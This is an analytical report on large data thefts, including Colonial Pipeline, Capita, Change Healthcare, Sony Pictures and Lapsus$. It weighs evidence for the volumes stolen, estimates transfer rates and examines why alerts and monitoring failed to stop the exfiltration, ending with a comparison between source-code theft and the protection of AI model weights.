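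The gang DarkSide took nearly 100 GB from Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in two hours on Thursday 6 May 2021, according to Bloomberg News' *Colonial Hackers Stole Data Thursday Ahead of Pipeline Shutdown*. That is an average of about 111 Mbit/s. The gang then locked the company's computers, and on Friday Colonial shut down a pipeline system that supplied nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. The 100 GB figure comes from two unnamed people involved in the company's investigation. They were probably in a position to know, but their figure is weaker evidence than one a regulator has examined. Colonial had not replied to Reuters when Bhalla (2021) repeated the figure.

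In October 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, fined two Capita companies £14 million over a data theft in March 2023. Capita is a British outsourcing company with about 34,500 staff, and its services include running pension schemes. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) bases its timeline on an incident report by Microsoft and Capita's own review. At 17:26 on 29 March, the intruder began sending data out through a piece of malware called SystemBC, which carried only 1.76 GB in all. The next day the intruder switched mainly to Rclone, an ordinary program for copying files to cloud storage, and took about 973 GB more. The average rate was 90 Mbit/s if this took the whole of 30 March, and higher if it took less time.

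The size of the Change Healthcare theft is much less certain. The company processes about half of all medical claims in the United States. Its notice to patients says the theft took place between 17 and 20 February 2024 and describes the amount only as "a substantial quantity of data". The gang BlackCat claimed to have taken terabytes, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024), a lawsuit against the company and its owners. The Attorney General also alleges in a press release that the hacker took "terabytes", but the word may have come from the gang, and gangs sometimes make false claims on the sites where they publish stolen data.

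The claim of "terabytes" implies at least about 2 TB. Transferring that much over four full days would require an average speed of 46 Mbit/s. The theft affected nearly 190 million people, according to Ventra Health's *Change Healthcare HIPAA Substitute Notice*, so 2 TB would be about 10 kilobytes per person. That amount is believable for billing and insurance records, but it doesn't confirm the claim.

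| Victim | Volume | Transfer window | Average rate | First alarm | First effective response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Library, 2023 | 440 GB, measured | At most 6 hours on 28 October | At least 160 Mbit/s | 26 October, 52 minutes after the first sign of an intruder | None before the data left |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Nearly 100 GB, from unnamed sources | 2 hours on 6 May | About 111 Mbit/s | Not reported | None reported before the data left |
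| Capita, 2023 | About 975 GB, accepted by the regulator | 29 to 30 March, nearly all on the 30th | At least 90 Mbit/s on the 30th | 22 March, 8 minutes after the break-in | None before the data left |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | "Terabytes", claimed by the gang | 17 to 20 February | At least 46 Mbit/s, if it was 2 TB | 21 February, when encryption began | 21 February, after the data had left |
| Medibank, 2022 | About 520 GB, alleged by the regulator | Up to 49 days | At least 1 Mbit/s | About 24 August | 11 to 13 October, near the end of the transfers |

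All of these rates except Medibank's are far above the 2 Mbit/s average for APT1's largest theft. Part of the gap comes from how precisely the transfers are dated. APT1's average covers ten months, whereas the ICO could date nearly all of Capita's loss to one day. A fairer comparison averages Capita's 975 GB over the whole intrusion, from the break-in on 22 March to the start of encryption on 31 March. That gives about 10 Mbit/s, still five times APT1's rate.

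Five well-documented attacks suggest that a large theft doesn't have to be slow. Attackers took about a terabyte of data from Capita in little more than a day, over a connection that its clients and staff were also using. Five attacks are too few to establish what is typical, and medians across hundreds of incidents are a better guide.

### What encryption reveals and what it hides

Encryption exposes a ransomware attack almost immediately, but in these attacks the gang has already taken the data. At Capita, encryption began at 00:22 on 31 March, within about a day of the main transfer. The British Library's staff discovered the attack about six hours after 440 GB of data had left its network. The gap was about a day at Colonial and probably no more than that at Change Healthcare. At OPM, by comparison, at least seven months passed between the theft of the background investigation records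 and the alert that led to its discovery.

The intrusions were also short. BlackCat's intruder logged in at Change Healthcare on 12 February 2024 and encrypted its systems nine days later. The data transfer took less than half of that time, from 17 to 20 February, although Ventra Health's notice gives those dates for the attack itself. The whole attack on Capita also took about nine days.

A victim may discover the encryption long before it knows what the gang took. Change Healthcare confirmed on 7 March, 15 days after the encryption, that the gang had taken a large amount of data. On 13 March it obtained a copy of the stolen files that was safe to examine. Witty expected the review to take several months, partly because the attack had compromised the files that investigators needed to read. The British Library couldn't work out exactly what was in the 22 stolen databases until it had rebuilt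 some of its database systems.

In January 2024, Capita gave the ICO figures that added up to about 4 million people affected. In September it corrected the total to 6.66 million. It had counted some people twice, but it had also left out the pension services it managed, which made a much bigger difference. The OPM and Equifax investigators could count the people affected but published no total in bytes. The amount of data taken from Capita and the British Library is fairly well established, but the people affected were harder to count because the gangs had taken large numbers of assorted files that somebody then had to read.

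Paying a ransom doesn't bring stolen data back. Colonial paid nearly $5 million within hours of the attack, two people familiar with the payment told Turton, Riley and Jacobs (*Colonial Pipeline paid hackers nearly $5 million ransom in cryptocurrency*, 2021). UnitedHealth paid about $22 million in early March 2024. The Nebraska Attorney General alleges that another group began leaking Change Healthcare's files in April, after one of BlackCat's partners complained that it had never received its share. The British Library refused to pay, and Rhysida put its data up for auction and then released it.

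Medibank's thief seems to have relied only on the threat of publishing the data. The public parts of the Australian Information Commissioner's court filing describe the theft, the approach to Medibank and the release of the data from 9 November 2022, but no encryption. The intruder had up to 49 days to take data, far longer than in the other four cases, which fits the idea that encryption usually cuts a theft short. But this is only one case, and the intruder may have planned to encrypt Medibank's systems later and run out of time.

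### Alerts that nobody acted on in time

An employee at Capita downloaded a malicious file, probably unknowingly, at 07:52 on 22 March 2023. Eight minutes later Capita's security software raised an alert at the second-highest of four levels. According to the ICO, the alert was in plain English, gave the address of the affected laptop and included phrases such as "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation". Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour. At about 08:50 its system sent the security team another message, about a missed deadline.

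The intruder logged in at 12:21 with a domain administrator's account, which can control much of a company's Windows network. The next day Capita's software detected malware collecting passwords from the laptop's browsers. The intruder no longer needed the laptop by the time staff isolated it at 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours and 7 minutes after the first alert.

Capita objected that its software had stopped the malicious process immediately. It also said that its security team couldn't disconnect the laptop and had raised a ticket for someone else to do it. The ICO pointed out that Capita hadn't mentioned this in its earlier answers. The process had still run long enough to download two more pieces of malware, including QakBot, which often precedes ransomware. The ICO thought finding these should have automatically raised the alert to the top level.

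The ICO concluded that isolating the laptop within an hour, or even within four, would probably have prevented the theft. This is plausible because the laptop was the intruder's only known foothold that morning, and the intruder did not gain the administrator's account until 4 hours and 21 minutes after the alert. The gang could still have tried again by another route. Capita admitted the failings in a settlement after the ICO had first proposed fines of £45 million, so it had a financial reason to stop contesting them.

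Such delays were common at Capita, which often had only one analyst on each shift. The ICO considered three typical for a company of its size. From November 2022 to March 2023, the team met its one-hour target for between 19% and 29% of alerts at this level. Capita said it had been dealing with far more alerts than usual. The daily number at this level did double in March, but the team had done worse in December and January, when there were fewer. Managers had asked for more money in September 2022 and got approval the following January, two months before the attack.

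As far as the timeline shows, Capita also knew it had a serious security problem before it lost any data. On 28 March staff saw suspicious activity on three more devices and took them offline. That same day they let the original laptop back onto the network after a virus scan found nothing. At 09:22 on 29 March Capita declared a major incident and called in forensic specialists. The attackers took the first data eight hours later and nearly all the rest the next day.

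Disconnecting Capita from the internet that morning would probably have stopped the theft, but it would also have interrupted services for its clients, and the intrusion may still have seemed limited to a few machines. After Change Healthcare disconnected its systems, 74% of about 1,000 American hospitals in a survey cited by the Nebraska Attorney General reported direct effects on patient care. A company in Capita's position has to weigh certain disruption against a theft that may not happen, and it may have only hours to decide.

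Medibank took much longer to respond. The Australian Information Commissioner alleges that the neglected alerts of late August went to a security team's email address, and that more followed while the intruder was taking data. Medibank's team first responded to a serious alert on 11 October, about 48 days after the first alert. The next day, Medibank activated its crisis plan and hired the security company CrowdStrike to help contain the intruder, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Medibank Private Limited v McClure* (Wigney, Lee and Hespe, 2026). The alleged transfers ended on about 13 October, so the response probably stopped them, although Medibank didn't yet know that the intruder was taking data.

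In that judgment, from March 2026, the court refused Medibank permission to appeal against an order to give customers who are suing it three reports from the consultancy Deloitte, including one on the attack's root cause. The judgment's summary of the attack confirms that intruders took customer data between August and October 2022 but does not include the amount. A judge has set the customers' trial for October 2027 (Maguire, 2026, *Medibank data-breach trial in Australia set for October 2027*). Lawyerly reports that a judge favoured hearing the regulator's case jointly with theirs at first. Until the trial, the claims that 520 GB was stolen and that alerts were neglected remain allegations.

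The British Library's staff acted on their alert. The security manager extended the automatic block beyond its expiry, but the infrastructure team then decided that the account was safe to unblock. The attackers took the data about 48 hours after the alert reached the manager. Staff misjudged the evidence, and a faster response might well not have prevented the theft.

A second login factor might have made up for that mistake. The ICO's *Statement on British Library’s 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) attributes the attack's escalation to the lack of one on an administrator's account. The Library had said only that this gap probably helped the attackers get in. It had introduced a second factor for email and other cloud services in 2020, but not for its own servers, because of practicality and cost. The remote-access systems that intruders used at Change Healthcare and Medibank didn't require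 a second factor either.

### Alarms that never came

The intruder at Change Healthcare first used the account of a low-level customer support employee, whose password somebody had posted in a Telegram group the day before. The Nebraska Attorney General alleges that the intruder then broke into a server, created administrator accounts and took the data, and that nobody at the company noticed until the encryption began. If so, hiring more analysts to answer alerts wouldn't have helped, because there were no alerts. Witty's testimony is consistent with this. He dates the break-in to 12 February and the company's response to 21 February, and mentions no warning in between.

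The alarms at Capita, the British Library and Medibank were for suspicious programs, logins and altered files. None of the three discovered its intruder through an alarm about the amount of data leaving. Jisc, the Library's internet provider, measured the 440 GB, but no one warned the Library as a result on the night of the transfer.

The Australian Information Commissioner argues that Medibank should have taken all of a list of reasonable precautions, or a sufficient combination of them. One was an alert for "large or abnormal volumes" of data leaving servers that connect to sensitive systems. The ICO's two findings against Capita concern its slow response to alerts and its failure to stop intruders from moving around the network and gaining extra privileges, rather than whether it measured outbound traffic.

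An alarm triggered by the volume of outgoing data might not have stopped the theft from Capita. It would probably have gone to the same overstretched team, which in March 2023 met its one-hour target for only about a quarter of serious alerts. By 30 March Capita was already handling a major incident with outside specialists, so somebody might have treated the alarm as urgent. But a 58-hour wait would have been more than twice as long as the transfer itself at 90 Mbit/s.

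At the British Library, the amount of data that an alarm on outgoing volume could have saved depends on how fast the data was leaving. On 26 October the security manager received the alert 54 minutes after the system had blocked the activity, in the middle of the night. If a volume alarm had reached someone as quickly on 28 October, and that person had cut the connection at once, about 65 GB, or 15% of the total, would already have been taken. That assumes a speed of 160 Mbit/s, the slowest average that fits the known times. If the whole transfer took only an hour, nearly 400 GB would have been taken.

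## Sony Pictures, 2014

The hackers who attacked Sony Pictures, Sony's Hollywood studio, wiped its files instead of encrypting them for ransom. When employees logged on at about 7 a.m. Pacific time on 24 November 2014, their computers played the sound of gunfire and showed a fiery skeleton. The malware erased 3,262 of the studio's 6,797 personal computers and 837 of its 1,555 servers in about an hour, according to *Sony Pictures*, Elkind's three-part investigation for Fortune (2015).

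The hackers, who called themselves the Guardians of Peace, copied a great deal of data before wiping Sony's machines. The best-known figure for how much they took, 100 TB, came from the hackers themselves. The FBI blamed North Korea, which had threatened retaliation over *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about a plot to kill the country's leader.

### Where the figures came from

The security company Flashpoint emailed the hackers soon after the attack, using contact details they had briefly made public. The hackers replied that they had taken over a dozen terabytes from various Sony servers. About a week after the attack they were claiming about 100 TB, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Look Through The Sony Pictures Data Hack*. On 5 December they told Flashpoint they had taken "tens of Terabytes". By mid-December they were claiming over 100 TB, according to Cook's *The Sony Hackers Still Have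 A Massive Amount Of Data*.

The amount of data the hackers held should not have changed during those weeks, because they left Sony's network as soon as they had launched the malware. "Tens of terabytes" could loosely include 100, but "over a dozen" is a strange way to describe 100 terabytes. Different members of the group may have written the messages, or perhaps nobody had added up the files.

Business Insider's *9 Crazy Details About The Unprecedented Sony Hack* gives another figure, estimating that 11 TB of data was "released". That can't be right, because the hackers had released only about 235 GB by mid-December. The estimate may have come from someone close to the investigation, or it may be a garbled version of the hackers' first claim.

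A spokesman for FireEye, whose forensic experts Sony hired, told Elkind that with better defences, "Instead of, say, taking 10 terabytes of data, they might have gotten one." The "say" suggests that 10 terabytes was an illustration, not a measurement, though he may have had the real total in mind.

On 2 December, Krebs on Security (2014) reported, citing multiple sources, that the intruders had stolen more than 25 GB of sensitive employee data. The hackers had published a batch of almost exactly that size the day before, so the figure probably refers to the same files.

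Sony declined to discuss specifics with BuzzFeed News, which left the hackers' figure as the only one. The reference publisher EBSCO later wrote that "reports" put the theft at as much as 100 TB, though it added that nobody could determine the exact volume. EBSCO did not say in that sentence that the figure came from the hackers.

### What the hackers published

The hackers published the data in nine batches. Flashpoint downloaded and described them as they appeared.

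| Date in December 2014 | Main contents | Compressed size | Unpacked size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personnel files | 24.87 GB | 26.4 GB |
| 3 | Passwords, security certificates and lists of computers | About 36 MB | 1.18 GB |
| 5 | Financial records | 107 GB | 162 GB |
| 8 | Two executives' mailboxes | 2.8 GB | 7.3 GB |
| 10 | Anti-piracy and business documents | 5 GB | Not given |
| 10 | The general counsel's mailbox | Not given | 3.84 GB |
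| 13 | Deals and acquisitions | Not given | 6.45 GB |
| 14 | A distribution executive's mailbox | Not given | 5.53 GB |
| 16 | The chief executive's mailbox | Not given | 1.9 GB |

Flashpoint lists the second batch as 1.18 GB but its two archives as only about 36 MB, so the larger figure is probably the unpacked size.

The unpacked sizes add up to about 220 GB, counting the first batch of 10 December at its compressed size. Cook's estimate is 235 GB. The hackers also leaked five films, four of them unreleased, and copies of about 3 GB each would explain the difference. Without the films, the compressed sizes total 140 to 157 GB. If the hackers compressed the files before taking them, roughly that much of this material crossed the network.

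The published data is therefore about a quarter of one percent of the claimed 100 TB. The hackers told journalists that they would release everything once they worked out how to distribute so much. Distribution was difficult because file-sharing sites kept deleting their uploads within hours. At the pace of those first 16 days, publishing 100 TB would have taken about 20 years.

Still, the hackers' behaviour doesn't suggest a huge reserve of unreleased data. They promised a Christmas gift of "larger quantities of data", but the batch they labelled as the first gift was less than 2 GB. Flashpoint had seen nothing further by 26 December, although Sony had released the film by then. The hackers may have held data back, but nobody outside the group has seen evidence of most of the claimed 100 TB.

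### What the FBI established

The best official account is a sworn affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* by FBI agent Shields (2018), which supported an arrest warrant for Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The affidavit drew on about 100 search warrants covering some 1,000 email and social media accounts. It had to show only probable cause, so its claims about Park are allegations. Its technical findings about Sony come from forensic work and from the company.

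According to Shields, the hackers began researching Sony and sending malware to people connected with the film in early September 2014. On 25 September a Sony employee received an email with a link to a program disguised as a video. The program let the sender run commands on the computer. Between 26 September and 6 October, Sony's systems contacted seven times a Chinese internet address linked to the program, six of those times through that employee's account. Shields thinks this is how the hackers got in.

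The message on employees' screens on 24 November included five links to a long list of files. Sony confirmed that the listed files matched files on its servers. The hackers posted listings for hundreds of servers in all.

As in the C-17 case, the listings prove that the intruders had access to the files but not that they copied them. Anyone who can open a folder can save a list of its contents without copying the files, and a list of a million files might take up only 100 MB.

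The hackers may have got the figure of 100 TB by adding up the sizes of the files they could see. This is a guess, but it would explain why they claimed to have taken so much more than they published. 100 TB across 1,555 servers is about 64 GB per server, a believable amount for a film studio to store.

Some of the theft is certain. Sony used security features in the file to identify the leaked copy of *Annie* as its own pre-release version, and its employees verified confidential financial records that the hackers had linked to in an email. The hackers never leaked *The Interview*, although a copy was on a server they had broken into. They may not have copied it, or they may have withheld it because they didn't want anyone to watch it.

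Shields's affidavit on the Sony attack gives no total for the data stolen. He says the malware overwrote so much that investigators couldn't fully reconstruct what the hackers had done. Surviving connection logs made it "apparent when SPE's [Sony Pictures Entertainment's] confidential data had been exfiltrated", but the affidavit doesn't give the dates. Such logs often record the size of each transfer as well as its time, so investigators may know roughly how much was taken without having published the figure.

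### How fast the data would have had to leave

The longest transfer window that fits the FBI's account is 60 days, from the email of 25 September to the announcement on 24 November. Kevin Mandia, who led the forensic work, said the hackers moved the data over "several weeks", so the table below also gives rates for three weeks.

| Volume | Average rate over 60 days | Average rate over three weeks |
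|---|---|---|
| 100 TB, claimed | 154 Mbit/s | 441 Mbit/s |
| 12 TB, claimed | 19 Mbit/s | 53 Mbit/s |
| 235 GB, published | 0.36 Mbit/s | 1.0 Mbit/s |

Stealing 100 TB in 60 days would mean sending about 1.7 TB every day, a sustained rate of 154 Mbit/s. DarkSide took Colonial Pipeline's data at about 111 Mbit/s, but only for two hours. If the 60-day window is right, a theft that size should have been obvious to anyone who compared Sony's total outbound traffic that autumn with the month before.

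Mandia says the theft was harder to spot because Sony routinely sent giant files, which is a good explanation if the amount taken was one of the smaller figures. A feature film packaged for digital cinemas typically takes up 100 to 300 GB, about as much as all the published data. Even a dozen terabytes, sent at 200 GB a day over two months, might have passed for one extra film a day. For 100 TB, the studio would have had to overlook at least five extra films a day over the same period.

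According to Mandia, the hackers also sent the data in chunks from different servers to locations around the world. Sony had 30 data centres, so even 154 Mbit/s, spread across many connections, could have been a modest increase on each. A monitor that checked each connection separately might have missed the increase, but it should have been visible in their combined traffic.

Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), in *The Hacking of Sony Pictures*, a Columbia University teaching case, write that the hackers deliberately limited their upload speed and that the transfers then went unnoticed for months among Sony's ordinary media traffic, until the hackers had terabytes. The case study cites sources for many of its claims but none for the speed limit, and Mandia's statement to Elkind mentions chunks but no such limit. If the hackers did limit their speed, a theft of 100 TB becomes even less likely,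 because it would have required at least 154 Mbit/s without a break.

The 100 TB claim would be easier to believe if the intrusion had lasted longer. EBSCO says it might have lasted more than a year, and taking 100 TB over a full year would require an average of only about 25 Mbit/s. But other intruders had got into Sony's systems before, so older traces may not belong to this group. Better evidence, from the dated email and the contacts with the Chinese address, suggests that the intrusion began in September.

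### The argument over USB speeds

Some people thought the data had left on a portable drive instead of over the network. The website Gotnews calculated the copying speed from the sizes of the leaked files and the gaps between their timestamps, which can record when a computer finished writing each file. By its calculation, somebody had copied at least 182 GB on the night of 21 November at the speed of USB 2.0, a common connection for portable drives. Gotnews thought an insider had probably done it at a workstation inside Sony.

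The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the analysis on his blog, Schneier on Security, in the 31 December post *More Data on Attributing the Sony Attack*. He had been sceptical of the insider theory but wrote that these results pointed towards it. Gotnews itself had also suggested that hackers who already had the data might have made a local copy that night to prepare it for publication.

Many of Schneier's readers objected to the USB claim. One pointed out that the connection can't be identified from the copying speed, because ordinary disks and office networks can run at the same speed. The hackers could also have gathered the files on a compromised machine inside Sony before sending them out, which would leave similar timestamps. Another reader defended the analysis, arguing that hardly anything except USB 2.0 gives a steady 500 Mbit/s. But the nominal maximum for USB 2.0 is 480 Mbit/s,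 and real transfers are slower, so a steady 500 Mbit/s would be evidence against a USB 2.0 connection.

A third reader said that a local copy wouldn't change the type of timestamp Gotnews had used. That depends on the copying program, and the same is true if an insider copied the files to a portable drive. Anyone can also alter timestamps afterwards.

The leaked data is also inconsistent with a single night of copying. According to Flashpoint, the newest message in the inbox of Amy Pascal, the studio's chief, was dated 23 November, so somebody was still taking data two days after the supposed USB copy. The connection logs are stronger evidence, because they showed data leaving over the network. An insider could still have taken some of it separately, but Mandia found no evidence of that.

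The security company Norse, which had tried to sell its services to Sony three weeks before the attack, blamed laid-off employees. On 29 December it presented its case to the FBI, which responded that there was "no credible information" to implicate anyone but the North Koreans. Norse later concluded that North Korea had carried out the attack with "some assistance" from former employees, Elkind reports.

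Even if an insider used a portable drive, the 100 TB figure is still doubtful, because copying that much at the top speed of USB 2.0 would take 19 days without a pause. Copying the 182 GB would take about 50 minutes.

### What Sony was watching

Sony monitored its network, but with gaps. In autumn 2013 it moved the studio's security monitoring from an outside company to a team at the parent corporation. One firewall and 148 routers, switches and web servers then went unwatched for months, according to a September 2014 audit by PricewaterhouseCoopers that the hackers later leaked. Steinberg and colleagues, however, say that the studio's own staff, rather than the corporate team, were watching a firewall and 100 computers. Outgoing traffic passes through firewalls and routers, so they are natural places to measure it.

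The auditors warned that Sony might not detect or resolve incidents on these devices in time. The corporate team did detect some incidents, alerting the studio to 193 in ten months. None of the published accounts describes an alert about large outbound transfers in autumn 2014, or establishes whether Sony had a system that could have issued one.

Flashpoint cites a Bloomberg report that intruders in 2013 stole "gigabytes of data" from Sony's corporate network several times a week. A report carried by PropertyCasualty360 (2014) said that Sony had spent millions of dollars but was still struggling with flaws exposed by a 2011 breach. PBS's *Sony emails reveal a studio with poor Internet security practices* (2014) reports that the studio had significant outages shortly before the 2014 attack and blamed them on software flaws and inattentive technical staff.

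Sony's antivirus software recognised only known malware, and the studio had no extra protection for most of its secrets, so the hackers met little resistance once they were inside. They stole seven sets of administrators' credentials and mapped the whole network. They then wrote the names of about 10,000 Sony computers into their malware, which Shields took as a sign of long, hidden reconnaissance.

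Experts disagreed about whether Sony should have noticed the theft. J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Elkind it was "astounding" that the hackers had removed so much unseen, since most corporate networks have software meant to flag unusual transfers. The experts Fortra's commentator consulted thought most companies had nothing that would reveal such transfers.

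Sony's spokesman said Mandia had explained how the hackers' methods made the theft "virtually undetectable". Mandia was working for Sony, which faced lawsuits from employees and had a reason to present the theft as unstoppable. The spokesman also cited an FBI official's remark that the malware would have got past 90% of defences, but that remark was about the malware, not the outgoing data. Mandia's description is fair for a few hundred gigabytes in a film studio's traffic but hard to believe for 100 TB.

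Sony's executives received their first warning from the attackers. In an email signed "God'sApstls" on 21 November, the attackers demanded money from five executives and threatened that the studio would be "bombarded as a whole". Sony's spokesman said that executives forwarded the email to the FBI. It didn't mention stolen data, though by then the hackers had probably taken most of what they later published. Sony found out about the theft three days later, when the hackers displayed a message on employees' screens that read, "We've obtained all your internal data".

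## The Lapsus$ thefts of source code, 2022

In March 2022 a group called Lapsus$, which stole mainly source code (the text programmers write to make software), boasted about a theft from Microsoft while it was still going on. Microsoft then interrupted the theft. Sony had also learned of its theft from the thieves, but only after they had finished.

Lapsus$ had 8 to 10 known members in April 2022, mostly in the UK and Brazil, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board was a panel of American officials and private-sector security experts. It heard from nearly 40 organisations and individuals, but it couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, and some victims declined.

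In August 2023 a London jury found that Arion Kurtaj, 18, had committed 12 offences, including blackmail, according to LBC's *Jury finds teenager responsible for computer hacking spree* (2023). Psychiatrists had assessed him as unfit to stand trial, so the jury decided only whether he had done what prosecutors alleged. The jury also convicted a 17-year-old of blackmail, fraud and a computer offence. Prosecutors had accused both of hacking the chip designer Nvidia in February 2022 and threatening to publish its intellectual property.

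Police had arrested both teenagers the month before the Nvidia attack, according to SC Media's *Teen Lapsus$ hackers found guilty of high-profile cyberattacks*. When Kurtaj received an indefinite hospital order, the City of London Police said he had carried on after police seized his devices and a court bailed him. Neither LBC nor the police say how much data the pair took, so the verdicts are better evidence of who was responsible than of the size of the thefts.

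### How the group got in

Lapsus$ usually got in with an employee's login. According to Microsoft, the group bought some passwords on criminal forums and collected others with malware. It also bought session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a website. Like the tokens stolen from Salesloft, these can let a thief skip both the password and the second factor.

If Lapsus$ had only an employee's password, it could keep triggering login prompts on the employee's phone, hoping the employee would eventually approve one. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that some prompts arrived late at night. Lapsus$ also phoned help desks, pretending to be an employee who needed a password reset, and answered security questions such as "mother's maiden name". In other cases it moved an employee's phone number to a SIM card it controlled, so that it received the login codes sent by text message.

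The group also offered bribes. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that one leading member promised employees of American mobile phone companies up to $20,000 a week for "inside jobs". An employee who accepted only had to hand over a password and approve the login prompt, or install a program that let the group control a work computer. Unlike Manning or Snowden, these insiders didn't have to copy any files themselves. Microsoft found that the group had got into some organisations through such bribes.

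Once inside, the group searched internal websites and chat channels for more passwords. The Board describes one victim that kept administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet and another that had a shared document with instructions for accessing its source code.

According to Microsoft, Lapsus$ copied data to a computer that it had connected to the victim's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted link that lets staff work from home as if they were in the office. It made its connections appear to come from near the victim, because many companies have an alarm for an employee who seems to log in from two distant places within a few hours. A monitor might have missed the download because it would have looked much like a programmer copying code to a home computer.

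The group also worked quickly. An executive at one victim told Krebs on Security (2022) that the group's approach was "What can these 2-3 accounts get me in the next 6 hours?" Stolen logins often don't last much longer than that, since the real employee may try to use the same account. At 100 Mbit/s, a thief can copy 270 GB in six hours.

### Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft

Nvidia said it was attacked on 23 February 2022. It told SecurityWeek that the thief had taken employees' credentials and some proprietary information, but didn't explain in that statement how it discovered the theft. Lapsus$ first claimed responsibility on 24 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms company data was stolen in cyberattack last week* (2022), and had begun publishing the data by 1 March. Nvidia didn't answer CyberScoop's questions about a report that the attack had partly shut down its operations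 for two days.

Lapsus$ said it had taken 1 TB from Nvidia, which did not confirm the size (*Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse*, 2022). The Cyber Safety Review Board puts the amount published at about 150 GB. Lapsus$ had a reason to hold some data back, because it was demanding that Nvidia remove a feature that slowed cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. Taking 1 TB in a day would require an average of only 93 Mbit/s, so the claim is much more believable than the 100 TB that Sony's hackers claimed. Still, nobody outside the group has shown that it had the other 850 GB.

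The first 20 GB of Nvidia data that Lapsus$ published included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign its software, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted them for drivers, the programs that control hardware. Criminals used them almost immediately to make malware look like Nvidia's software.

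Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 190 GB from Samsung and published the same amount. The press reported the leak on 4 March. Samsung said the breach involved no personal information about customers or employees, according to the security company LevelBlue. The date of the break-in isn't public, so neither the dwell time nor the transfer rate can be calculated.

Lapsus$ posted a 9 GB archive of Microsoft files that unpacked to about 37 GB, Thurrott reported. It contained more than 250 projects, and security researchers who examined the files thought they were genuine, according to TechRadar. If the group compressed the code before downloading it, as little as 9 GB may have left Microsoft's systems. Microsoft did not say how much was taken. It said that one compromised account had given the group "limited access" and that no customer code or data was involved.

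The table adds Globant, an IT company whose code the group published at the end of March.

| Victim | Claimed volume | Published volume | What the company confirmed | Time to send the published volume at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1 TB | About 150 GB | Theft of credentials and some proprietary information | 3.3 hours |
| Samsung | 190 GB | 190 GB | A breach, without personal information | 4.2 hours |
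| Microsoft | 37 GB | 9 GB compressed, 37 GB unpacked | One compromised account and an interrupted intrusion | 12 minutes compressed, 49 minutes unpacked |
| Globant | 70 GB | 70 GB | A breach | 1.6 hours |

Most of these volumes appear in the Board's report, but the Board took them from press articles and security companies rather than measuring them. It describes its list as a mixture of public reporting, attackers' claims and disclosures by victims. The list also includes a theft of "over 10 petabytes" from a telecommunications company. Sending 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) would take about two and a half years at a full gigabit per second. The earliest known use of the Lapsus$ name was in June 2021, and the group seems to have stopped about 15 months later, in September 2022. It almost certainly didn't copy 10 petabytes, though it may have had access to systems that held that much.

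Sources also differ slightly on how much source code was stolen from the games company Electronic Arts. The Board gives 750 GB, while Krebs on Security and the security company Forescout give 780 GB. The theft became public in June 2021, before Lapsus$ was well known. The security researcher Allison Nixon linked it to the group through a Telegram account belonging to the group's apparent leader, which is stronger evidence against that member than against the whole group.

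### How Microsoft interrupted the download

On the morning of Sunday 20 March 2022, Lapsus$ posted a screenshot on its public Telegram channel to prove that it was inside Microsoft's systems. According to Tom's Hardware, the screenshot showed the initials of the account the group was apparently using to browse Microsoft's code, and the group soon deleted the screenshot. Thurrott reported that the group released the 9 GB archive on Monday, though Krebs on Security dates the announcement to Tuesday.

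Microsoft said on 22 March that its team was already investigating the compromised account "based on threat intelligence" when Lapsus$ posted its boast. Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods, which companies often get from criminal forums or from one another. Microsoft didn't say what the information was, but it could have been, for example, a report that somebody was selling the login.

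Microsoft wrote that the boast then "escalated our action" and let its team interrupt the group "mid-operation". So the boast sped up Microsoft's response, though it wasn't the first warning. Krebs on Security goes a little further, reporting that Microsoft could stop the download because the group had discussed its access publicly. The Board also describes thieves who lost their access by boasting about it, but it cites Microsoft and Krebs on Security, so its account isn't independent confirmation.

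Microsoft and a member of Lapsus$, writing on Telegram, both said the download had been interrupted. Microsoft had a reason to understate the theft, but the member's admission is good evidence because the group liked to show off its successes. The member could have been making an excuse for a disappointing release, although that seems less likely because Microsoft gave the same account.

The amount of code the interruption protected is harder to determine. Lapsus$ said it had published 90% of the code for Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and 45% of the code for Bing Maps and the voice assistant Cortana. A download that stopped partway could explain these uneven shares. But the figures are the group's own estimates, and it said it had released only some of what it had, so the gaps may reflect what it chose to publish.

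Microsoft was already investigating, so it might have closed the account even if the group hadn't boasted about the theft. But downloading the full 37 GB would take less than an hour at 100 Mbit/s, so a delay of a few hours could have let the group finish. Microsoft said the group's post sped up its response, and it didn't mention an alarm about the amount of data leaving. It would have had good reason to mention one if its own monitoring had caught the download.

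Unlike most data thieves, Lapsus$ often wanted its victims to know about the theft. After taking data, it often deleted the victim's systems to set off a crisis response, according to Microsoft. Members then joined the victim's emergency calls. Three people who responded to the attacks told Fortune (2022) that the hackers had taunted staff on Zoom. A victim could therefore discover a Lapsus$ theft soon after it happened, even without working monitoring.

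The Board found that organisations were especially resilient if they used an app or a physical token as the second factor, or could quickly detect suspicious account activity. One victim later introduced a check for stolen session tokens on Slack, a workplace chat service. Another set up its security software to keep running if an intruder deleted one copy. The Board doesn't mention measuring outbound data in its account of how victims improved detection.

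### Source code and model weights as targets

Source code is one of the closest parallels to AI model weights in these cases. Both can be among a company's most valuable files, and the company keeps them in known places that many staff need to use. A programmer may copy a code repository, which holds a project's files and their history, several times a week, so one more copy attracts little attention.

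In March 2022 Lapsus$ used T-Mobile employees' VPN logins, bought from criminals, to download more than 30,000 of the company's source code repositories, according to ITPro's *LAPSUS$ breached T-Mobile systems, stole source code*. T-Mobile denied that the group had obtained customer or government information. Copying thousands of repositories is unusual, so an alarm on the number that one account copies in a day could have detected the theft even if the files were small.

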